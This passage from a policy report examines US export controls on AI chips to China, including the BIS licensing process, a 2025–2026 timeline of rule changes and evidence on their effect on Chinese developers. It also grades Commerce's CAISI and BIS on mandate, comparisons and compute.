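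3. The seller applies to BIS, naming the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to respond.
4. Officials apply the policy for that kind of chip. A "presumption of denial" means that they will nearly always refuse. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application.
5. If the departments disagree, a committee under a Commerce official decides. A department that loses can appeal, ultimately to the president.
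6. A license usually comes with conditions, such as a ban on resale. BIS can send officers to check where the chips went.

The measure in the first step encourages companies to design chips just below the limit. Nvidia built the H20 for China this way. It has fast memory, which helps in running models, but only about 15% of an H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic. By the formula in the compute test, 100,000 H20s would need about 195 days for 10^26 operations, while 100,000 H100s would need 29.

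### Two years of changing rules

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world, and puts Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, on the Entity List |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Commerce drops the worldwide rule just before companies have to comply |
| July and August 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20, and Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15% of the revenue from such sales |
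| September 2025 | BIS extends the Entity List to companies that listed firms own by half or more |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends that extension for a year, as part of a truce with China |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the much faster H200, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | BIS replaces its presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review |

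The January 2026 rule is still the general policy. Exporters can sell China chips like the H200, which matches the H100's speed and has more memory, if they meet several conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The seller must certify that American customers won't face shortages, and it can't ship more than half as many chips to China as it sells in the United States. Nvidia's newer and faster generations remain off limits. Semafor, reporting on the Z.ai release that followed GLM-5.2, described the administration as still easing limits on some chip sales while worrying about Chinese models. It quoted an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who called the policy "incoherent".

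The payments create a new conflict of interest in export licensing. The 2018 export control law forbids fees for licenses, so the administration collects its 25% on the H200 as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, 100,000 chips would bring in $750 million, almost four times BIS's 2025 budget of $191 million. The bureau doesn't keep the money, but its superiors now gain from each approval.

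### Does withholding chips buy time?

Supporters of the controls argue that training and running the best models takes enormous numbers of chips, so a country with fewer chips falls behind, which gives the leader time to test its models properly. Critics answer that the controls convince China it is in a fight for survival, and that it then builds its own chips faster. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes the leader safer and more enmity makes it less safe, so a control that increases both could make the leader either more or less safe.

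There is good evidence that the export controls have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, then gone back to Nvidia's for training. A BIS official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimate used in the compute test.

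Z.ai is the best example on the other side. It has been on the Entity List since January 2025. It released GLM-5 13 months later, having trained the model entirely on Huawei chips, according to TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026). GLM-5.3 followed within another six months. Training GLM-5 didn't need a giant cluster. The model uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, and Z.ai reported training it on 28.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that makes about 7 × 10^24 operations, which 10,000 H100-class chips could do in about 20 days. The trend toward training with less compute therefore weakens the controls.

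Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and complained that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He had an interest in selling more chips, but Huawei later became China's main source of AI computing power, as he had warned, and that is hard to reverse. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials found this insulting and discouraged companies from buying the chip.

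China also retaliates. Ten days after BIS extended the Entity List in September 2025, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earth metals, which American weapons and electronics need. Each side presented its rule as a security measure, much as Jervis would have expected. Both suspended their rules after Trump met Xi Jinping. BIS's suspension was due to end in November 2026, so a partner should check whether the Entity List extension is back in force.

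The controls can't explain all of China's hurry, since Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before Washington first restricted AI chips. The lag in hacking ability doesn't settle the matter either. It has stayed under a year, which is less than supporters might have hoped for after four years of controls, but nobody knows how small it would be without them.

Restrictions on models raise a similar dispute. In June 2026 the US government limited two new Claude models to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to one of them. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later and argues that such restrictions make downloadable models more attractive. If customers turn to Z.ai for this reason, it gains money and users even if China has not caught up at all.

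The export controls have most likely gained the United States some months on China and given China more reason to make its own chips. Whether those months improve safety depends on how American institutions use them. Commerce currently spends $10 million a year on CAISI, while the Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days.

### Opposite grades in one department

CAISI's result on the mandate test is mixed. It finds faults and gets some of them fixed, but Lutnick also told it to promote the industry it tests, and it can't stop a release. On the comparisons test it is defensive, mainly because of its 2026 reports. Lutnick's boast about DeepSeek doesn't count against the center, because its staff published results that didn't suit him.

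The center's use of compute is clearly defensive. For its evaluations of Chinese models, it rented cloud chips and ran models that others had trained. Its whole budget would pay for about 570 H100-class chips running all year at $2 an hour each, and training a model with 10^26 operations would take nearly 14 years of that budget. The million long tests discussed earlier would cost about $560,000 in computing, so a modest increase in funding could pay for much more testing.

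BIS's mandate is also mixed. The 2018 law requires it to restrict goods that would significantly strengthen another country's military, but only after considering the effect on the American economy. BIS prevents smuggling and can refuse a sale, but its superiors want the revenue from approvals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does worse on the comparisons test. Its export controls aim to keep China behind, which would earn a provisional grade of mixed, but little of the time gained has gone to safety testing, so the grade is race-accelerating for now. If the US government required frontier developers to use part of the lead for safety tests, BIS could return to mixed without changing its chip rules.

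Commerce's chip export bureau gets a mixed grade on compute. It would count as defensive if it only denied chips, but it also helps favored buyers build large systems. In November 2025, Commerce authorized two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips.

| Unit | Mandate | Comparisons | Compute | Most committing partnership |
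|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Mixed | Defensive | Defensive | Placing staff |
| BIS | Mixed | Race-accelerating | Mixed | Joint testing |

The two units get opposite grades on the same test because they use China's lag differently. CAISI measures it to find out which dangers are spreading, while BIS aims to preserve it. A single average grade for the department would describe neither unit, and would hide the fact that the secretary, who wants to export American models, also oversees the people who look for faults in them.

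A safety group could work with BIS to test whether AI chips can reliably report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. It could also lend staff to CAISI, preferably under a written agreement that stays in force if the director changes.

CAISI isn't yet fit to hold the power to block a training run because it lacks the defensive mandate that power requires. Congress could provide the mandate in the same law that granted the power. The law would have to end the center's duty to promote the industry, give its director a fixed term, and require it to publish its findings on American models by a deadline, with only the dangerous details removed. The center would also need far more than $10 million.
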